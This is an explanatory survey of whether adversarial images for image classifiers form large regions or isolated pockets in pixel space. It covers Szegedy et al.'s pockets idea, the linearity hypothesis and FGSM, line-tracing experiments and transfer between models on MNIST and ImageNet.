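# Whether adversarial images form large regions of pixel space or isolated points, and what experiments with shallow and deep classifiers show

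## Pixel space, decision boundaries and what "large" can mean

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately changed very slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into named classes, labels it wrongly. The classifier labels the original picture correctly, and people see little or no difference between the two. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers have since proposed many explanations, including the hypothesis that networks respond too linearly to their inputs, but they have still not agreed on one, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

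Part of the disagreement is whether adversarial images are isolated points among all possible images, so rare that only a deliberate search finds them, or belong to large regions where the classifier is wrong throughout. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested this by adding random noise to adversarial images and checking whether the classifier still gave the wrong label. How to interpret their results and those of later experiments depends on what "large" means in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

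### Images as points

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 784 numbers fix a point in a space of 784 dimensions, called pixel space. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the possible images fill a cube with sides of length 1, with the all-black and all-white images at opposite corners. Points close together are images whose pixels differ only a little.

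Nearly every point in this cube is an image that looks like static. Someone could pick the 784 pixel values at random for a lifetime without producing a legible digit. Real pictures vary in far fewer ways than the number of pixels would allow. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of a single class have about 10 to 20 effective dimensions.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, 60,000 for training classifiers and 10,000 for testing them. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels. The part of ImageNet that researchers usually use has more than 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. OverFeat, the ImageNet network in Tabacof and Valle's study, takes pictures of 221 by 221 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so its pixel space has 146,523 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs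 in ten classes. They are 32 by 32 pixels, also with three colour values per pixel, so their pixel space has 3,072 dimensions.

### Classifiers as divisions of the space

A classifier assigns a label to every point of pixel space, including images that look like static, and so divides the space into regions, one for each label. A region may consist of several separate pieces. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and choose the highest, so the two highest scores are equal on the boundary.

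Logistic regression, called softmax regression when there are more than two classes, is about the simplest classifier of this kind. For each class, it multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. On MNIST that takes 7,840 weights and ten constants. It is a shallow classifier because there are no layers between the pixels and the scores. *Softmax Regression*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that any two of these scores are equal along a flat surface. Everything on one side of a flat surface is a half-space, so the region where one digit scores higher than the other nine is the overlap of nine half-spaces.

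Such a region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the region is all in one piece. Nine comparisons can constrain at most nine independent directions, so an image can move in at least 775 of MNIST's 784 dimensions without affecting any comparison, until some pixel reaches pure black or white. A shallow classifier therefore cannot have a pocket, a small region of wrong labels surrounded by correctly labelled points, though it can have a thin slab or wedge of wrong labels.

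Curved regions and regions in several pieces require a deep classifier, which has layers of computation between the pixels and the label. Convolutional networks are the usual choice for images. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes their main component, a small grid of weights that slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A grid that detects an edge therefore works wherever the edge appears. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without this step, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

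Tabacof and Valle used one shallow classifier and two deep ones. The shallow one, logistic regression, misclassified about 7.5% of MNIST digits, and a deep network with two convolutional layers misclassified 0.8%. The other deep classifier, OverFeat, came fourth in the 2013 ImageNet classification contest. Its top five predictions left out the correct class for 14.2% of the photographs.

An adversarial image exists wherever the decision boundary passes close to a correctly classified image. That part of the boundary may enclose a small pocket, or it may equally be the edge of a very large region that runs close to real images without cutting through them. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) draw the two cases side by side and argue for the large region.

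### Measuring a distortion

The distortion is the difference between an adversarial image and its original, pixel by pixel. Researchers report its size in two ways. Writing x for the original, x′ for the adversarial image and n for the number of dimensions:

- the size per pixel (root mean square) is √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n);
- the total length (L2 norm) is √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points.

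For an image with n pixel values, the total length of a perturbation is √n times its size per pixel. The factor is 28 on MNIST, about 55 on CIFAR-10 and about 383 for OverFeat. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the shortest total length but reported sizes per pixel, so their figures must be converted before they can be compared with lengths reported elsewhere. For one shallow classifier on MNIST, they needed an average change of 0.062 per pixel to make it misclassify every digit. That is a length of about 1.7, compared with 28 for the distance from the all-black to the all-white image.

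The choice of measure affects any comparison between datasets. A distortion of length 1.7, the same as on MNIST, comes to about 0.0045 per pixel on an OverFeat picture. That is barely more than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, and nobody would see it. Some attacks limit a third quantity, the largest change to any single pixel. Tanay and Griffin point out that this measure gives the same value to a change in one corner pixel and an equal change across the whole picture, which people would hardly regard as equivalent.

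*Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (Wegner, 2021) shows that when each of d coordinates receives independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation 1, the length of the noise vector is almost always close to √d. Random noise with standard deviation 0.062 per pixel on MNIST therefore also has a length of about 1.7, and differs from the adversarial distortion only in direction.

### Six senses of "large"

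A claim that adversarial images form large regions could mean any of the following.

- The wrong label survives random noise. The experimenter adds noise to an adversarial image many times and counts how often the label stays the same (a noise probe).
- The wrong label persists along a line. Moving from the original through the adversarial image and onwards, one measures how far the wrong label lasts.
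- Many independent directions lead to a wrong label. From the original image, one counts the mutually perpendicular directions in which a small step crosses the boundary. A related number is the dimension of the region itself, the count of independent directions in which it extends.
- The region is connected, so that a path leads from any of its points to any other without a change of label.
- The region takes up a notable share of the volume. For the whole cube, this share is the chance that a completely random image falls inside. One can also ask for the share within a short distance of a real picture, which may be very different.
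- The region comes close to every image, so that a short step from any starting point reaches it.

A drawing can show how some of these meanings of "large" differ. The dots on a spotted cloth may cover a third of it and leave no place far from a dot, yet they are not connected. A single thread laid back and forth over the same cloth is connected and passes close to every point, but covers almost none of the area. In a thin slab, the label lasts indefinitely along a line that runs parallel to the slab, but changes almost at once along a line that cuts across it.

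In high dimensions, nearly all of a cube's volume lies close to its surface. Wegner's notes give the rule that shrinking a d-dimensional cube's sides by a factor of 1 − ε leaves (1 − ε)^d of its volume. CIFAR-10's pixel space is a unit cube with 3,072 dimensions, so a cube with sides of 0.99 at its centre fills 0.99^3072 of the volume, about 4 parts in 100 trillion. A random image has, on average, some 31 pixel values in the outermost hundredth of their range, and a single one is enough to put it outside the smaller cube.

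By most of the other standards this cube is very large. It is connected, and adding noise of 0.1 per pixel to the image at its centre leaves that image inside the cube more than 99% of the time. The corners of the unit cube, which are the farthest points from it, are only 0.28 away in Euclidean distance, while two random images are typically about 23 apart. A region can therefore tolerate noise and lie close to every image even though a random draw will almost never land in it.

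Salvatore and colleagues measured about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072 for the set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class, and they infer that the set fills nearly all of image space. The number of dimensions alone cannot establish that, since the 0.99-cube has all 3,072. Their argument about adversarial images depends only on closeness, a weaker condition.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial images to the rational numbers (fractions such as 3/7), which are an extreme case of closeness without volume. Every real number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, yet the fractions have a total length of zero, so a number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1. Tanay and Griffin use this to construct a classifier for separating positive from negative numbers that labels irrational numbers correctly and rational numbers incorrectly.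 It is correct on a randomly drawn number with probability 1, even though every number has errors arbitrarily close to it.

Digital images have a limited number of brightness levels, so they can only approximate this. Suppose a classifier reads every MNIST digit correctly unless its 784 brightness levels, counted from 0 to 255, add up to a multiple of 1,000. About one image in a thousand gets a wrong label. An attacker can turn a typical digit into one of these images by raising black background pixels by no more than two levels each, which is invisible. Changing any single pixel by one level then restores the right label. This example shows what isolated adversarial images would look like, although no one would build such a classifier and it is hard to see why training would produce one.

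### Why the answer matters

Cameras and compression software introduce small errors that aren't designed to fool a classifier. If misclassified images are as sparse as in the MNIST example, these errors will seldom produce a wrong label, even when misclassified images lie very close to the original. Tabacof and Valle therefore thought that adversarial images would be much less worrying if they were isolated or confined to very thin pockets.

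If adversarial images were isolated points, a defender could also counter them easily by adding a little noise to each incoming picture before classifying it. An adversarial image would almost always return to its correct label, and ordinary pictures would keep theirs. This fails when the adversarial region is wider than the noise, and noise strong enough to move an image out of the region may also spoil ordinary pictures. Randomised smoothing is a more careful version that averages the classifier's predictions over Gaussian noise.

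Adversarial images made for one classifier often fool another. Tabacof and Valle suggest that wide regions help to explain this, because a second classifier with a slightly different boundary would still get most of the region wrong. If adversarial images were isolated points, they would fool both classifiers only where the points coincided.

These concerns require different measurements. The risk of accidental errors depends on what share of the points immediately around real images are misclassified, while the noise defence depends on how stable the label is around the adversarial image. An attacker who knows the classifier and faces no such defence needs only one misclassified point close to a real image.

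## The first adversarial images and the idea of isolated pockets

Szegedy and colleagues note that researchers had assumed a good network would still label a photograph of a dog correctly after a few of its brightness values were changed slightly. In 2013 they tested this assumption by searching for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They found such a change for every image they tried, and the idea of isolated pockets comes from their attempt to explain this result.

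### The search for the smallest change

Write x for the original image, with m pixel values between 0 and 1, r for the change, f for the classifier and l for a wrong label that the experimenter picks in advance. The problem is then:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The first condition is that the classifier assigns the chosen wrong label. The second is that every pixel stays between black and white, so the result is still an image.

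Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change, and the loss measures how badly the scores fit the label l.

A label jumps from one class to another without warning, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

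minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalized. If c is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its correct label, and if it is too low, the image gets the label l but changes more than necessary. The paper describes finding the smallest c that works, but because c multiplies the distortion, the largest c that works gives the smallest distortion. Tabacof and Valle multiply the loss by the constant instead, so the smallest working value is the one to find. They start with a tiny constant and double it until the label changes. Then they repeatedly halve the interval between a value that fails and one that succeeds.

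Both groups solved the penalised problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that follows the slope of a function and uses its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing. "Box-constrained" means it keeps each variable within fixed limits.

Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would find the shortest distortion if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips in which a search can get stuck). The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the search finds a short distortion but not necessarily the shortest, and the distances they report are upper limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial image. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, later used formal verification to construct adversarial images and prove that no closer ones exist.

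### What the search found

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, mislabelled 64 photographs after changes averaging about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the usual 256 brightness levels. The paper prints a random selection of the altered pictures, all of which AlexNet labelled as ostriches. The search also worked on a much larger network with about a billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube. A car detector built on that network no longer recognised cars after hard-to-see changes to the images.

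On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues attacked six classifiers. Three were softmax regressions that differed only in their weight decay, a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The sixth was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with a softmax classifier on top. An average change of 0.058 to 0.14 per pixel was enough to reduce each classifier's accuracy on the training images to zero.

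### Pockets and rational numbers

The paper contains two remarks about where adversarial images lie, the first in a discussion of training methods. Many researchers were adding deformed copies of images to their training sets, which Szegedy and colleagues thought inefficient. They wrote that adversarial images are low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever finds but an optimiser can find directly. When they mixed adversarial images into the training of a small MNIST network, its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with weight decay alone.

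The second remark, in the closing discussion, concerns why a network that labels new images well would fail on near-copies of them. Szegedy and colleagues offer a "possible explanation" that adversarial images have such a low probability that a test set almost never contains one, yet the set of them is "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so there is one near virtually every test image. They add that they "don't have a deep understanding" of how often such images occur, and leave this to future research.

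The two remarks describe slightly different things. An image in the middle of a pocket would keep its wrong label under weak enough noise, because the images immediately around it are also misclassified. If adversarial images were instead like rational numbers, even the weakest noise could change the label, since irrational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every rational number.

Neither version is easy to check from test results. A statistician's slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), record a participant, Martin Azizyan, observing that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of images with no effect on its expected error rate. The presenter agreed, but wished "good luck" to anyone trying to prove that such a set of "adversarial dogs" exists.

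### The comparison with random noise

Szegedy and colleagues supported the claim of low probability by comparing adversarial changes with Gaussian noise. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, equal to the full range from black to white, to MNIST digits. The digits became hardly readable, but 51% still got the correct label. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel, roughly a sixteenth as large, left none correctly labeled.

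Weaker noise had little effect. The two networks with hidden layers made no errors on the training images without noise, and they still made none with noise at a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than most of the adversarial changes. At 0.3, they misclassified 4% to 5% of the images.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found the same contrast on ImageNet. Small adversarial changes fooled ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, on 94.2% of photographs. They tried 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as large, on each of these vulnerable photographs, and only 2.5% of them were misclassified even once.

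Adversarial images are therefore rare among the points around a real image, but they could still form large regions rather than isolated pockets. In hundreds of dimensions, a random step hardly moves towards any particular boundary, so it would miss even an enormous region close by.

### Images that fool more than one network

Szegedy and colleagues also tested the images that fooled one classifier on the others. The table shows the percentage of MNIST training images that four of the classifiers got wrong. The first column of results is for the softmax regression with the weakest weight decay.

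| Change to the images | Softmax regression | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial for softmax regression | 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial for softmax regression with stronger weight decay | 87.1 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Adversarial for 100-unit network | 28.9 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
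| Adversarial for 200-unit network | 38.2 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial for autoencoder | 23.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |

Images that fooled the deep networks raised the softmax regression's error from 6.7% to 29% and 38%. Few adversarial images transferred in the other direction, except those from the softmax regression with stronger weight decay, which fooled the deep networks 36% and 27% of the time. Those images had a larger distortion, 0.1 per pixel, but random noise of that size fooled neither network.

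These classifiers all learned from the same images, which might have given them the same weak spots. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then altered test images to fool the first network. The second misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When they enlarged each distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel without changing its direction, the second network's error rate rose to 43%. With noise of 0.1, its error rate was less than 3%.

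Transfer is hard to explain if adversarial images lie in isolated pockets, because different networks would need pockets in the same places. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, ask why several extremely non-linear models should agree about points so unlike their training data. They find this agreement especially surprising if adversarial images are like the rational numbers among the reals, common but found only at precise locations.

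Adversarial images could still lie in isolated pockets if the data determine where the pockets form. The two halves of MNIST contain the same kind of handwriting, and the 2013 paper suggests a connection between a network's blind spots and the data. Most of the shortest distortions also failed to transfer between networks.

The results for the lengthened distortions are harder to explain with small pockets. The extra 0.04 per pixel adds about 1.1 to the total length, two thirds of the distance already covered. If the pockets were small, that step should have carried most images out of the far side and back to the correct label. Instead, the first network still misclassified all of them, and the second misclassified many more than before. Either the pockets are at least that deep, or the images that left one nearly always landed in another. A large region explains the second network's additional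 errors more simply. The shortest distortion takes an image only just past the first network's boundary, which will often be short of the second network's, and a longer step in the same direction crosses both.

More recent measurements on ImageNet follow the same pattern. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 photographs to fool ResNet-50, using a simple attack of ten small steps. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the altered images, and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, misclassified 36.5%. A vision transformer, which has a very different design, misclassified 7.5%. Another attack they tested searches for images that stay misclassified under a further worst-case disturbance, which means that nearby images are misclassified too. It fooled VGG-16 87.8% of the time and the transformer 23.8%.

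### A coherent picture without a mechanism

Tanay and Griffin show that the comparison with rational numbers is at least coherent. They describe a classifier for positive and negative numbers that labels irrational numbers correctly and rational numbers incorrectly. The square root of 2 is irrational, so it gets the correct label. The number 1.4142 is less than 0.00002 away but gets the wrong label, because it equals the fraction 14142/10000. Longer decimals are also mislabeled and come even closer to the square root of 2. Adding random noise to any rational number, however weak the noise, gives an irrational number with probability 1 and so restores the correct label.

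An ordinary network cannot behave exactly like this because its scores are continuous, so they change as little as one likes if the change in the pixels is small enough. If a wrong class has the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. The rational-number rule, by contrast, jumps at every number. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) notes that most machine learning methods assume the inputs where a classifier's output jumps have probability zero.

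*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that when a two-class network with smooth non-linear activation functions is trained from random initial weights, its decision boundary is, with probability 1, a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The comparison with rational numbers can therefore hold only approximately, with a great many tiny pockets instead of points. Continuity alone does not set a lower limit on the size of these pockets.

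Tanay and Griffin object that nothing explains why training should produce such pockets. In their reading, Szegedy and colleagues only suggest in the 2013 paper that the strong non-linearity of deep networks makes pockets possible. Szegedy and colleagues did calculate upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product over the eight layers is about 790,000. They stress that large limits do not prove that adversarial images exist. Scores that change steeply with the input would not create pockets either, since a linear score can be just as steep. Three of Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST classifiers were softmax regressions, which cannot have pockets, and the search found adversarial images for those too.

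Some learning rules produce finely scattered errors. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, train a classifier on two numbers, 0 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one. They build it from Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of oscillating curves. Its curve gets both numbers right but crosses zero repeatedly between them, and the label changes at each crossing. As the degree of the polynomials rises, the stretches of wrong labels become narrower and more numerous. However, this classifier is wrong about half the time, so its errors are not improbable. Barati and colleagues also concede that their theory cannot explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks of different designs.

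Errors can also be close to nearly every image when they form one large region. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the volume lies close to any region that is large enough, an effect called concentration of measure. Several theorists have used it to argue that adversarial images are inevitable. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that real image classes are packed into much smaller regions than these arguments assume. They do not settle whether adversarial images arise mainly from the geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

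Goodfellow and Szegedy, two of the 2013 paper's seven authors, soon abandoned the idea of isolated pockets. With Shlens, they wrote in 2014 that space is "not full of pockets of adversarial examples" and that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow also calls small pockets a myth, arguing that networks misclassify most arbitrary points in space. One network he tested labelled roughly 70% of random noise images as horses, with high confidence. But random noise is far from any photograph, so a network could mislabel nearly all of it and still have only small pockets of errors around real pictures.

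## The linearity hypothesis and the line-tracing experiment

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the linearity hypothesis as an alternative to the idea that adversarial images lie in isolated pockets. Under this hypothesis, adversarial images exist because classifiers respond almost linearly to a large number of pixels, so many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. A linear score cannot produce isolated pockets, so if deep networks also behave almost linearly, their adversarial images should lie in large regions that an attacker could reach with a single quick calculation.

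### The dot-product argument

A digital image with the usual 256 brightness levels discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when no pixel differs by more than that, but a linear classifier can still do so if the images have enough pixels.

Leaving out the constant, a linear score is the weighted sum of the pixel values, written as the dot product w·x. Now add a change η in which no pixel moves by more than ε. The new score is

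w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Pixel i contributes wᵢηᵢ to the second term. That contribution is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as the weight wᵢ. Choosing every pixel this way gives

w·η = ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of pixels. Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

Suppose a logistic regression classifier separates 3s from 7s using 784 pixels and weights with an average size of 0.1. A positive score means "3", and one image of a 3 scores 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. If each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.25, the worst change lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6, to −14.6. The probability of a 3 is then less than one in a million. A change of 0.064 per pixel would have been enough to change the label.

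Random changes of the same size affect the score far less, because they raise it at some pixels and lower it at others. If every weight has size 0.1 and every pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7. A change that matches the signs of the weights moves the score 28 times as much. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found Gaussian noise so much less harmful than adversarial changes, without assuming that adversarial images lie in isolated pockets.

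The effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. With weights of 0.1, moving every pixel by one brightness level shifts the score by 0.3 on MNIST and by 57 on one of OverFeat's much larger pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues call this a sort of "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures, because the classifier responds to the faint pattern that matches its weights even when other patterns in the image are much stronger. The comparison assumes that the scores of ordinary images grow more slowly with image size, which Tanay and Griffin dispute.

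Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, restate the argument in terms of total length and take the original score into account. For most inputs of length √n, meaning those with no special alignment to the weights, a linear score is about as large as the length of the weight vector. A step of length 1 along the weights changes the score by exactly that length, so a step of about length 1 can reverse the score's sign. With 784 pixels, the input is 28 times as long as the step. Training aligns the weights with real images to some extent, so a trained classifier may need a longer step.

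### From linear models to deep networks

Engineers build deep networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Sigmoid units flatten at both ends of their range, but engineers tune them to work mostly in the middle, where their response is nearly linear.

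Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that a ReLU network is exactly piecewise linear. Pixel space divides into cells, and inside each cell every class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much these weights change between an image and its adversarial counterpart.

If they change little, the recipe for linear models carries over, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient ∇J lists how fast the loss J rises as each pixel gets brighter. For a small change η,

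J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x).

The right-hand side is linear in η, so the worst change with no pixel moving by more than ε is

η = ε sign(∇J(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient only once, in a single backward pass through the network, using backpropagation as in training. The L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues required much more computation.

In the best-known example, from Goodfellow and colleagues, the ImageNet network GoogLeNet labels a photograph as a panda with 60% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99% confidence after an FGSM change about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image. On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 caused both a softmax regression and a deep maxout network to misclassify most test images. This change has a total length of 7, about four times the average distortion in Szegedy and colleagues' earlier attack on a softmax regression.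 Goodfellow and colleagues defend a change this large by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

They count the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for the hypothesis. That success shows that the slope at the original image points towards a nearby wrong label, but not that the scores are close to linear all the way there, since a poor linear approximation can still point in a useful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM steps and recomputes the gradient after each, finds more adversarial images within the same limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates a network's worst-case vulnerability, and Salvatore and colleagues take PGD's advantage as a sign that local non-linearity matters.

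### Threes and sevens

For logistic regression the linear approximation loses nothing, and FGSM finds the most damaging change possible for a given ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Write y = 1 for one digit and y = −1 for the other. The model is right when the margin y(w·x + b) is positive. FGSM adds −εy sign(w) to the image, which changes the margin to

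y(w·x + b) − ε Σ|wᵢ|.

The perturbation reduces every image's margin by the same amount, ε Σ|wᵢ|. At ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Nearly every digit had therefore started with a margin smaller than 0.25 Σ|wᵢ|.

FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and the negative of that pattern to every 7. To a person, the pattern looks like noise with no obvious connection to either digit. The misclassified 3s all lie in the half-space on the "7" side of a flat boundary, and moving further in the same direction never restores the correct label. The adversarial images for this model therefore lie in a large region.

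The 99% error rate depends on how the model was trained as well as on the number of pixels. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, repeated the experiment with weights that started as the average 3 minus the average 7, and with weight decay during training. At the same ε the error rate fell to 59%, but the error rate on unaltered digits rose to 4%. Changes along these weights are also easier to interpret, because the average 3 is visible in altered 7s, and some altered digits are ambiguous even to people. Both models classify 784-pixel images with a flat boundary, but their boundaries have different orientations. Multiplying all the weights by a constant would have made no difference, because the margins and the effect of the alterations on the model's score would have changed by the same factor.

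### Tracing one line

A deep network's decision boundary need not be flat, so Goodfellow and colleagues tested directly how far from the original image a wrong label persists. They used a maxout network trained on MNIST in the ordinary way and one image of a 4. They computed the FGSM direction once, at the original image, then varied ε from negative to positive values, which moved the image along a straight line through pixel space. At each point they recorded the network's scores for all ten digits.

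The scores were "conspicuously piecewise linear" as functions of ε. The network gave the correct label only on a short stretch around the original image. Beyond that stretch, the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε, and the scores became more and more extreme. Goodfellow later published a second trace, made by adding between −10 and +10 times an adversarial change to a photograph of a car. The scores are again linear far from the original.

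Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial images occupy "broad subspaces" rather than fine pockets. They argued that a change to an image only needs a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss and a large enough size, ε. Half of all directions have a positive dot product with the gradient. In 784 dimensions, however, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so a step along it typically has to be about 28 times as long as a step along the gradient to raise a linear loss by the same amount. Many of those longer steps would leave the cube of possible images before reaching the decision boundary.

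The trace is evidence against the comparison with rational numbers, under which the label should flicker between right and wrong along the line. It is also evidence against pockets that are small in every direction. The wrong labels around this image persist along a line, so they meet one of the standards for a large region.

The piecewise linear shape is weaker evidence than it seems, because a maxout network consists of weighted sums and maxima, so its scores are piecewise linear along every line, whatever its adversarial images look like. It is more informative that the pieces looked long and the label rarely changed, but even this depends on how closely the experimenter spaces the points. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that computes a piecewise linear network's output at every point of a line. In a network that advises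 aircraft on avoiding collisions, they found that evenly spaced samples had missed a stretch of "strong left" inside a longer stretch of "weak left".

Much of a long trace also lies outside the space of images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, any ε above 1 makes every altered pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The digit becomes hard to recognise well before then, and an unrecognisable picture with a wrong label is not an adversarial image in the usual sense. Only the part of the trace just beyond the boundary is directly relevant to small distortions.

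The main limitation of the line-tracing experiment is that it tests images along only one line. MNIST's pixel space has 783 directions perpendicular to that line, and the region of wrong labels could be very thin in all of them. If the region were a tube of radius 0.1 around the line, for example, the trace would show the wrong label for the tube's whole length. Yet random noise of 0.01 per pixel, less than three brightness levels, has a total length of about 0.28 and would move almost any image out of the tube. Linear scores would rule out such a tube, but the experiment was meant partly to establish whether the scores are linear away from the line.

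Proofs about networks with random weights show that near-linearity in all directions implies more about adversarial regions than near-linearity along one line. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) considers inputs of length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The network's output and the length of its gradient are both about 1, and the gradient hardly changes within a distance of the input much shorter than √d. A single gradient step of roughly constant length therefore reverses the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) uses the same kind of local linearity for deeper networks. In both cases the boundary must be nearly flat around the point where the step crosses it, so the region beyond is broad at that scale. Montanari and Wu cover networks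 of any width but prove near-linearity only along the gradient, which guarantees an adversarial image but does not establish how broad the region around it is.

These theorems describe networks before training. For trained networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the exact linear pieces on the line between MNIST or CIFAR-10 images and their FGSM versions. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction did. The gradients further along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the assumption behind the linearity hypothesis is false.

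Their result is compatible with the long stretches of wrong labels in the earlier traces. Those traces extend far from the data, so bends close to the original image are hard to see on a plot. How fast a score rises along a line depends only on the gradient's component in that direction, which may vary less than the full gradient. A wrong label can also persist through many bends, as long as the same class keeps the highest score. The region could therefore be broad even if the linear explanation is wrong.

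### Wrong labels shared between models

The hypothesis would also explain why adversarial images transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that neural networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier learns similar weights from different parts of the training set, so different networks should have similar weak directions and even make the same mistakes.

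To test this, they made adversarial images for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow classifiers, a softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network scores an image by how close it is to a template for each class, so its response is far from linear. The table shows how often each classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network.

| Shallow classifier | Among all images that fooled the maxout network | Among images that fooled both classifiers |
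|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first column by the second shows that about 65% of the images transferred to the softmax regression and about 29% to the RBF network. The second column removes this difference and compares only which wrong label the classifiers assigned.

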